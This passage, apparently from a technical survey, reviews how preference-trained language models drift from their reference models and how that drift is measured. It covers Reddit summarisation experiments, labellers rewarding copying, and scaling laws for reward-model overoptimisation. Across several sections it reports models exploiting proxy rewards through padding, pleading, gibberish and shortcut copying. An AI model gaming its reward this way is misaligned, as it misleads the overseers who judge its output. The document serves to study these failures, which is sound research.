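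A single score such as KL or MAUVE still does not show which features of the writing changed. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) places texts on six dimensions of style and compares models with a human corpus. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human corpus overall. An instruction-tuned model did badly on certain texts because its versions had nearly the same position on two of the dimensions where the human originals differed. A developer can use this kind of result to decide which features to examine.

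### Plotting quality against drift

Distance from human text is not quality, and the most direct measure of quality is whether people prefer the trained model's answers to the reference model's. Such win rates need a control for length, because raters may favour longer answers for their length alone. One method adds length to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(s_A-s_B+\gamma(\ell_A-\ell_B)\big)$$

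Here $s$ is a model's quality score, $\ell$ is the length of its answer, and γ is fitted to the data. Setting the lengths equal gives the controlled win rate. If a model wins 65% of comparisons and the length term contributes 0.4 to each, the controlled rate is about 55%. The correction can be too large when the extra length adds useful information, so both the raw and controlled rates are worth reporting.

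Ziegler and colleagues controlled length by showing raters continuations that ended at a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens. Three people judged each of 1,024 excerpts, and the model trained on 5,000 human comparisons beat the reference on positive tone 88% of the time. The sampling error is about one percentage point, but they left out error bars because they had no estimate of the larger variation between training runs. They also warned that raters from the same pool had supplied the training data, so a high win rate could partly reflect those raters' habits. In the same paper's summarisation experiments, raters favoured models that mostly copied from the source.

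A sound report would plot the controlled win rate against KL for several training strengths, with more than one seed at each. It would also include the reference model, at zero KL and a 50% win rate. Several points can show whether half the drift would have achieved the same quality and whether quality had already peaked, which cannot be determined from a single trained model. Comparing training methods on one KL axis takes further care, because models with the same KL can differ in how much their behaviour has changed.

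The caption for a plot of reward against KL should name the reference checkpoint and its temperature, the prompts, the average answer length and the estimator, and give KL per answer and per token. To show how far the policy has moved from the pretrained model, the plot needs a second horizontal axis with KL measured from that model. For the story continuations, the curve would start above zero on that axis, because GPT-2 had already moved towards fiction before reward training began.

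## Reddit summaries: when people prefer the model to its training text

In the story experiment, limiting drift from the reference model generally kept the stories coherent, which was part of the task. The view that drift is harmful is harder to defend for Reddit summaries, because the human-written summaries the model learns to imitate are often mediocre. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3-style models at OpenAI to write summaries that people preferred to the ones in the training data. The paper is the strongest early case for drift as a benefit.

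The data came from about three million Reddit posts whose writers had added a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a short summary of their own post. The researchers removed duplicates, follow-up posts and some sensitive topics, and kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. That left 123,169 posts, roughly two thirds of them about relationships. The researchers held out about 5% of the posts for validation.

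The experiment's win rates and KL figures use different baselines. The win rates compare a model's summaries with the posters' own, while the KL figures measure how far the model has drifted from one fine-tuned on the posters' summaries. Neither measures how far the model has moved from the pretraining text.

### Why imitation misses the goal

Stiennon and colleagues give three reasons why a model that fits human summaries well may still write poor ones.

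One problem with the likelihood objective is that it treats serious and trivial errors alike. Suppose that writers choose evenly between "partner" and "boyfriend", but a model gives these words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The mismatch adds 0.22 nats to the average loss at that position. Suppose that at another position the model gives 10% of its probability to the wrong person, so that the summary sometimes blames the victim of an argument for starting it. This adds 0.11 nats. Balancing the synonyms therefore reduces the loss twice as much as correcting the person, although a reader would care only about the false statement.

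Poor demonstrations are another problem, because the loss is lowest when the model produces each kind of human summary, including careless ones, as often as it appears in the training data. Labellers who later scored the Reddit summaries from 1 to 7 gave only 23% of them the top mark.

The last reason is that mistakes can compound when the model writes. During SFT, it predicts each token from the human text before it. When it samples, it continues its own text, and any mistake there makes the text less like the training data, so later predictions become less reliable. Even without this compounding, a 1% chance of error at each token would put at least one error in about a third of 40-token summaries.

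### The "smart copiers" of 2019

Human judgments can correct for these problems only if they capture quality, and an earlier attempt showed how they can fail to do so. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used preference training to teach a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to summarise the same kind of Reddit posts, as well as news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They used 60,000 human labels, each recording which of four summaries a person judged best. In their main version, they applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, without first doing SFT on human summaries.

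Labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, and its skill was in skipping greetings and other preamble. Taking the first three sentences of the source is even simpler, and labellers preferred the result to the model's summary for 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

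Copying made the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each data set, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries contained only supported statements. The counts for a supervised model were 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked mainly for copying because it was quick, and they acknowledged a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what labellers had judged. On four-way Reddit comparisons, labellers picked the same summary as the researchers 46% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

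A 96% win rate over human text is therefore weak evidence by itself, because the model had drifted towards what the labellers rewarded, which was partly a shortcut.

### Training on 64,832 comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues redesigned the labelling with this failure in mind. They collected judgments in large batches instead of continuously while the model was training, which left time to check them. Labellers received paid training and regular feedback and could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers dismissed the worst performers. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what they thought each one meant without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguous wording. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

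Models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters went through the usual sequence of SFT, reward modelling and PPO. SFT used the Reddit summaries. The reward model was trained on 64,832 comparisons, which paired summaries from the posters, the supervised models and successive preference-trained models. PPO used a KL penalty of strength β = 0.05. It needed posts but no human summaries, so it could use a larger set of 287,790 posts.

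The final 1.3B model was 18 nats from its supervised starting point, and the 6.7B model was 14 nats from its own. For summaries of at most 48 tokens, 14 nats is at least 0.29 nats per token, close to the 0.33 for the story continuations. At β = 0.05, the penalty for a 14-nat drift is 0.7 points of reward. A reward gap of 0.7 corresponds to a predicted preference of 67%, so the penalty allowed a large move in return for a modest predicted gain.

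### What labellers preferred

Labellers preferred the 1.3B preference-trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times its size, the figure was 43%, so training a larger model to imitate the users' summaries had not been enough to match them.

The 6.7B preference-trained model had a still higher win rate, about 70%, but its summaries were longer. After the researchers corrected for length, its win rate fell to about 65%. Length accounted for around a third of the gap between this model and the supervised model of the same size.

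Labellers also scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage of the important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The preference-trained models scored higher than the supervised ones on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. Some of that gain probably came from length, since longer summaries can cover more points. Labellers gave the 6.7B preference-trained model's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for its supervised counterpart and 23% for the Reddit summaries.

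One post shows the kind of error involved. A woman with two jobs had forgotten to give one manager her schedule, so she had no shifts that week. The supervised 6.7B model wrote that she had been scheduled for the wrong week, which is fluent and plausible but false. The preference-trained model got the fact right. Labellers gave the supervised model's summary an overall score of 3, the preference-trained model's a 5 and the poster's own a 6, so they did not always prefer the model's summary to the human one.

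Copying doesn't explain the result this time. The researchers measured the share of a summary's word pairs that also appeared in the post in the same order. At 6.7B parameters, this share was 46.0% for the preference-trained model and 48.9% for the supervised one. At 1.3B, however, the preference-trained model copied slightly more, 53.3% against 49.0%.

The gains also carried over to news. The Reddit models summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles without further training, and labellers scored the summaries on the same scale.

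| Source of the news summary | Average length, characters | Overall quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained 6.7B model, with examples in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B model after SFT on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model after preference training on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model after SFT on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human news summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11B Google model, after SFT on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
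| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Supervised fine-tuning on Reddit left the 6.7B model no better at summarising news than the pretrained model. Preference training on Reddit brought it close to a model trained on news, with summaries little more than half as long. This improvement is some evidence that the model learned more than the tastes of labellers reading about relationships.

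The last row resembles the copying problem of 2019, so the researchers read a sample of 143 comparisons. In 20 of them, labellers had rated the article's opening at least three points above the human summary. Of those 20 human summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article, and here too a model that imitated them perfectly would have reproduced the faults. The summaries probably had these faults because they were website "highlights", written for readers who could already see the headline.

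### Likelihood as a measure of quality

If the supervised model is a good model of human summaries, its log probability for a summary measures how typical that summary is. Stiennon and colleagues tested whether more typical summaries were also better. They took pairs of summaries written by the same model, so that differences between models could not affect the result, and counted how often various measures matched a labeller's choice. Random guessing would match it 50% of the time.

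| Measure used to pick the better summary | Pairs from the 1.3B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B preference-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Greater length | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Log probability, 1.3B supervised model | 58.7% | 54.5% | 48.0% |
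| Log probability, 6.7B supervised model | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% |

ROUGE is a standard automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE and log probability helped somewhat in ranking the supervised models' summaries but did not help in ranking those of the preference-trained model. That model's summaries were harder to compare, as the lower agreement between labellers shows, but the reward model still ranked them better than chance. Using a larger supervised model to compute log probability did not reliably improve the rankings.

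Figures of 47% and 48%, with standard errors of about two points, are consistent with chance. Among summaries from a model that already writes competently, likelihood is therefore no longer a guide to quality, though this does not mean that unlikely summaries are better. This is partly because every extra token lowers a text's total log probability. On these pairs, the shorter summary had the higher log probability about 70% of the time, while labellers slightly favoured the longer one.

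The reward-tilted reference suggests another part of the explanation. Suppose the trained model is at its optimum and gives two summaries, $a$ and $b$, the same probability. Then

$$\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)=-\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

If the trained model is equally likely to produce two summaries, the one with the higher reward must be less likely under the reference model, because otherwise the trained model would produce it more often. Real pairs are not exactly equal in probability and real training does not reach the optimum, but the same tendency remains. Consistent with this, the 6.7B reward model and the 6.7B supervised model's log probability ranked the same summary higher in 61.5% of pairs from the 1.3B supervised model, but in only 44.7% of pairs from the preference-trained one.

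This limits what we can conclude from a fall in likelihood. Text that is extremely improbable under a model of human writing is usually bad, like the gibberish from the unpenalised story model. But when two summaries are both sensible, the difference in their likelihood reflects brevity and conventional wording as much as anything a reader wants. We would therefore expect a preference-trained model's loss on the original Reddit summaries to rise even if every summary it writes had improved.

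### Where further drift did harm

The improvement had a limit. Using an earlier 1.3B reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then 0.05 took the drift from 3.8 to 9.4 and then 19.0 nats, so halving β multiplied the KL by five. Human ratings rose at first. As the KL grew further they levelled off and fell, although the reward model predicted continued gains, and in the end its scores ran opposite to human preference. (Later experiments with a simulated judge fitted curves to this pattern.)

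At about 250 nats, the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, but in bizarre, ungrammatical English. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It then added rude complaints and a plea for help, as did the summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent.

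Tests of the final reward models show milder forms of the same faults. When people edited summaries to improve them, the 6.7B reward model scored the edited version higher for 89% of the edits that added length, the same rate as human judges. For edits that shortened the summary, the rate was 66% for the model and 76% for people (the paper's main text gives 62.6% for the model). The researchers also added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. The 1.3B reward model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time. Training a model to maximise these scores will exploit such biases and exaggerate them.

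The same reward models were good at detecting the serious errors that likelihood training underweights. Given a summary and a copy with the participants' roles reversed, the 6.7B model scored the original higher 97% of the time. The first 14 nats of drift reduced such errors but added some padding. Far beyond that point, padding and pleading dominated the summaries.

Some of the PPO model's KL from the supervised model was unnecessary. Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which draws n summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With n = 64, its KL from the supervised model is only about 3.2 nats. At the same average reward, people rated best-of-n and PPO summaries similarly, but the PPO model had drifted further.

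### Would better demonstrations have closed the gap?

The supervised models learned from whatever Reddit users had written, while the preference-trained models also learned from thousands of hours of careful labelling. In a fair test, labellers would have spent the same number of hours writing excellent summaries for SFT. Stiennon and colleagues say that this was too expensive, so their results can't show how much of the benefit came from learning from comparisons and how much came from better data.

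Two later studies resemble the missing test but fall short of it. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) divided up to 20,000 training examples between SFT and DPO. Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. Above that, a larger share of preference data usually did better. On summarisation, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT matched 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. But the SFT examples were again the original Reddit summaries, so extra SFT data meant more text of the same mixed quality. GPT-4o also judged the results, rather than a panel of people.

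Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, found that the exact split of the annotation budget between SFT and RL often matters little. For most of their tasks, allocations spanning 55% to 75% of the possible range came within 10% of the best result. Their summarisation task also used the Reddit summaries for SFT, and they scored it with a version of ROUGE, which measures resemblance to those summaries and so can't measure improvement over them. The flat result for summarisation may mean that the split is unimportant, or only that the score misses real differences in quality.

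Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tested better demonstrations in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. They had an InstructGPT model summarise 100 Reddit posts, wrote criticisms of the summaries and had the model revise them. They then fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the best revisions. Human evaluators preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% when it was trained on the unrevised summaries. With 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of five points, so the improvement is uncertain. Still, after supervised training on a tiny set of good examples, the model roughly matched the Reddit users, which a 13B model trained on the full Reddit set had failed to do in 2020.

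*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest thing to the missing experiment. Experienced annotators wrote 5,000 new summaries of at most 48 tokens, and evaluators preferred these to the Reddit summaries 72% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7B model had beaten the same kind of text at about the same rate before length control, though with different judges. People who took care could evidently write about as well as the preference-trained model, and "better than the human summaries" in 2020 had meant better than casual Reddit summaries.

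Although the new human summaries were better, GPT-3 fine-tuned on all 5,000 of them did no better than GPT-3 fine-tuned on model-written revisions. The best system combined the revisions with comparisons. It drew 64 summaries from the model trained on revisions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Evaluators preferred its output to the new human summaries 50.8% of the time, and it beat systems that used either kind of feedback alone. Better demonstrations would probably have closed much of the gap that Stiennon and colleagues reported, but in this experiment adding comparisons still improved on imitation alone. The budgets were unequal, since the whole project cost $40,000 and 5,000 summaries is far fewer than 64,832 comparisons.

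*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a 770-million-parameter T5 model on the same human judgments, taken from Stiennon and colleagues' data. The first continued SFT on the preferred summaries. The second used a contrastive loss, which pushes the preferred summary's log probability above the rejected one's by a set margin. A ranking model trained on the human comparisons estimated how often each version would beat the Reddit summaries.

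| Training | Estimated win rate against Reddit summaries | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| Further SFT on summaries that labellers had preferred | 51.7% | 31.2 |
| Further SFT on the best of eight samples from the model | 65.4% | 28.3 |
| Contrastive training on ranked samples | 86.2% | 38.0 |

The ranking model had also chosen the samples for the last two rows, so its estimates for them are probably too high. The order is supported by a test in which people chose the best of four summaries for each of 100 posts. They picked the contrastive model's summary 73% of the time, the Reddit user's 13%, the original SFT model's 5%, and that of the model with further SFT on its best samples 5%. The contrastive model's summaries were longer, but it kept its lead when the researchers compared summaries of similar length.

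The further SFT raised raters' average quality score from 3.10 to 3.32, compared with 3.82 for the contrastive model. SFT on the winning summaries cannot use the losing ones, so it can make a good summary more likely but cannot directly lower the probability of a fluent summary with the wrong person in it. Contrastive training can lower that probability directly because it compares the two summaries.

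## A simulated human judge: when further drift lowers quality

Human ratings of the Reddit summaries rose and then fell as the models drifted further from their supervised starting point. Measuring that curve in detail would require new human ratings for every model at every level of drift. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

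Their "gold" reward model was a 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project, and they defined an answer's true quality as its score from this model. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train much smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they took a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that had already been through SFT on human demonstrations, optimised it against each proxy, and measured its gold score and its drift from the SFT model. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies to imitate the fact that real human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

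### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence. They set the initial model's average gold score to zero and fitted one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here β is a coefficient fitted to the results, not the strength of the KL penalty, which was zero in almost all of these runs. The values of α and β differ between the two methods.

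The square root has a simple justification. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Tilting the reference then shifts this distribution upwards without changing its shape, and a shift of $s$ produces a KL divergence of $s^2/2\sigma^2$ nats. A divergence of $K$ nats can therefore raise the average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is proportional to $d$. In both formulas the α term grows in this way, and the β term describes how much the proxy's errors reduce the gain.

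For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance, $\alpha/(2\beta)$, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, so the peak is at $d=\exp(\alpha/\beta-1)$ and its height is $\beta$ times that distance. This slope is infinite at $d=0$, so the formula cannot be right for very small drifts. The researchers kept the formula because the alternatives either extrapolated worse or needed another coefficient.

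Some invented coefficients show how sensitive the peaks are to β.

| Method | α | β | KL at the peak, nats | Peak gold reward | KL at which the whole gain is gone, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.1 | 25 | 2.50 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.4 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 148 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The new results followed the predicted curve. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula after seeing all the data, so its good fit is weaker evidence.

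### Why the gold score falls

One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 samples, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it picked a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore also scored a wrong answer above the right one, and single prompts follow the average curve only loosely.

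Random noise in the proxy would not produce a fall. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then among answers with a given proxy score (measured from the average) the expected gold score is

$$\text{gold}=\text{proxy}\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score, so it keeps rising as long as the proxy score does.

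Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to the proxy misjudging answers unlike those it learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy learns to score longer answers higher, and optimisation pushes the model towards lengths at which longer answers are no longer better. They think ordinary noise lowers α, and failures on unfamiliar answers account for most of β.

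### Bigger reward models and more comparisons

A larger proxy has a smaller β, which moves the peak further out and makes it higher. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size, so the whole benefit of size came from the smaller β. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In principle, a developer could use small reward models to estimate how far a language model can be optimised against a larger one before quality starts to fall.

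Reward models of every size did hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that point, more data raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but the coefficients followed no clear pattern as the data increased. New comparisons helped much more than repeated ones. Validation loss was 0.684 after four passes through 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000, while random guessing gives 0.693.

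In a comparison of only two sizes, the size of the policy (the language model under training) mattered less than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL, and the proxy overstated the gold score by almost the same amount for both.

### The KL of best-of-n

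Nobody has to estimate the KL of best-of-n from samples, because a formula gives it. Rank all possible answers by reward, and let $u$ be the share of the reference model's answers that score lower than the one in hand. For a single sample, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ samples its density is $nu^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

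The last step holds because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$ samples. The formula gives 0.64 nats for $n = 4$, 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 nats for $n = 60{,}000$.

The derivation treats $u$ as continuous, which assumes that no answer comes up twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound on the KL. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n always returns the better one, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing as n increases. At n = 4 the true value is 0.46.

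The formula is nearly exact when $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely answer is much smaller than 1. At an average of one nat per token, a 30-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-13}$, so the formula is nearly exact even at n = 60,000. An answer as short as "A sponge" may well appear many times among the samples, in which case the formula overstates the drift. The 3.2 nats for best-of-64 Reddit summaries is also an upper bound, though probably close to the true value. Beirami and colleagues also showed that best-of-n can beat a single sample from the reference at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 80% for n = 4.

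### Reinforcement learning spends more

In the gold-model experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold score and to over-optimise. Best-of-n only selects among answers the reference model wrote, and doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats of KL. Reinforcement learning changes the network itself, and each update starts from the result of the last. If the updates keep pushing in roughly the same direction, $d$ grows in proportion to the number of steps and KL grows with the square of that number, so doubling the training quadruples the KL. Gao and colleagues observed approximately this growth in runs without a penalty.

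The correction to the best-of-n formula cannot explain the gap away. It can only lower the KL of best-of-n, which makes the difference larger.

The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. At the same proxy score, reinforcement learning had a lower gold score at first, but it reached a higher peak. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is unsuitable for comparing how strongly different methods have optimised a model. A change unrelated to the reward can raise KL without affecting either score, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behaviour while adding very little KL. Within one method and one set-up, the scores still followed consistent curves when plotted against KL.

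### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained a policy with KL penalties of several strengths, against a proxy of the same 1.2-billion-parameter size. All the runs followed one curve of gold score against KL, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on it. Stopping an unpenalised run at that point would have given the same gold score. So the penalty did not steer the model towards better kinds of drift, which would have given penalised runs a higher gold score at the same KL. It did raise the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

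This result is weaker than it may sound. The researchers warn that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training run. PPO also limits how far each update moves the model from a recent version of itself. The researchers do not know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did. A penalty also had less to protect in this task, because the reward model scored the whole answer, not only its tone as in the story experiment.

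If the result holds, a penalty can set a stopping point, but finding the point where true quality peaks still requires some way to measure it.

### The same hump without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it might escape the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this on the Reddit summaries in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, the contrastive loss from SLiC-HF and IPO (identity preference optimisation). IPO aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and the rejected answer instead of an ever wider one. They ran each combination of model size and method at seven penalty strengths and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the original human summaries.

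For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. When the penalty was weak, most of the models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. IPO was the least prone to this, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no decline. The 1-billion-parameter models drifted furthest and deteriorated almost at once. Policy size had only a weak effect in the gold-model experiments, but a DPO-trained network is both the policy and the reward model, so making it smaller also weakens the reward model.

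The reinforcement-learning formula $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The DPO results therefore support a hump-shaped curve in $d$, but they don't show which of the two formulas is right. *RePO* (2025) applies the reinforcement-learning formula to another method of this family, replacing KL with the margin between preferred and rejected answers.

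Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the DPO loss not determining how much probability the model gives to answers missing from the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely. This is true of a model that gives each of them a probability of one half, but also of a model that gives them almost none and puts nearly all of it on the third answer, which no rater has seen. In real data, unseen answers vastly outnumber the rest. Penalising length changed the curve of win rate against KL, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased.

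The usual warning signs, training loss and accuracy at ranking preference pairs, had no clear relation to a model's win rate within each model size.

### When a KL limit cannot help

All these curves describe averages over particular reward models. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether keeping KL small guarantees anything about true quality. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.) They treat the reward as true quality plus an error, and the answer depends on how often the error is extremely large. The error's distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

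Take an error that exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. One answer in a billion from the reference model has an error above 1,000, and such errors average 1,500. Now let a model give these answers 1% of the time and otherwise behave exactly like the reference. Its average reward rises by about 15, and its KL from the reference is only

$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}}+0.99\,\ln 0.99\approx 0.15\text{ nats}$$

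True quality has hardly changed. When errors in the reward are rarer and larger, the same gain in reward takes even less drift. With errors above a million, one such answer in 100,000 is enough, and the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some model can reach any given average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

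An exponential tail is light enough to stop a model from gaining a large average reward through rare, huge errors while barely drifting from its starting distribution. If the error exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, then producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of answers raises the average reward by 10 but requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without bound.

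The proof shows that such models exist but not that training finds them. To see whether real reward models are vulnerable, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones. The scores of Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings of tokens. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of drift and added less than 0.03 to the average reward. Their search could cover only a tiny part of the possible texts.

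But light-tailed, independent errors should not produce the fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that a reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer. In an example adapted from theirs, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model errs only on answers within one standard deviation of the average. Those errors have a standard deviation of 2. About one answer in a thousand then scores above 6 because of a large error, while only one in a billion does so on merit. Selecting for very high scores therefore selects middling answers, even though neither quality nor error is heavy-tailed. A KL limit offers no general protection against this either. Kwa and colleagues also do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones do not.

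Capping the reward prevents the catastrophic case but creates a new error wherever the true stakes are unbounded. Another option is to penalise a different divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) analyses a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which is related to KL but weights large increases in probability more heavily. With a fixed limit on that divergence, the expected reward stays bounded for rewards with sub-Weibull tails, a class that includes some heavy tails but not the $1/t^3$ tail in the example above.

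### Tests with newer reward models

The largest recent repetition is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They looked for the law relating the peak to the amount of data, which had been missing since 2022. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

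$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit is the $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ from before. The second holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and, in this model, carry no information about any others. Beyond roughly $\log(pM)$ nats, further drift buys nothing. With $p=1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only 38%.

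To test this, Aouad and colleagues varied the number of training comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, against 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, almost as much, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. Returns still diminished when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. An idealised reward-tilted reference, computed by reweighting samples, gave the same pattern as best-of-n. The researchers did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, so their results don't test the claim that a KL penalty acts like early stopping.

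*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) finds only a weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and reward models of similar accuracy led to different results. This casts doubt on a 2022 conjecture by Gao and colleagues, who found weak evidence that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. Accuracy concerns only the order of the answers, which is all that best-of-n uses, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are.

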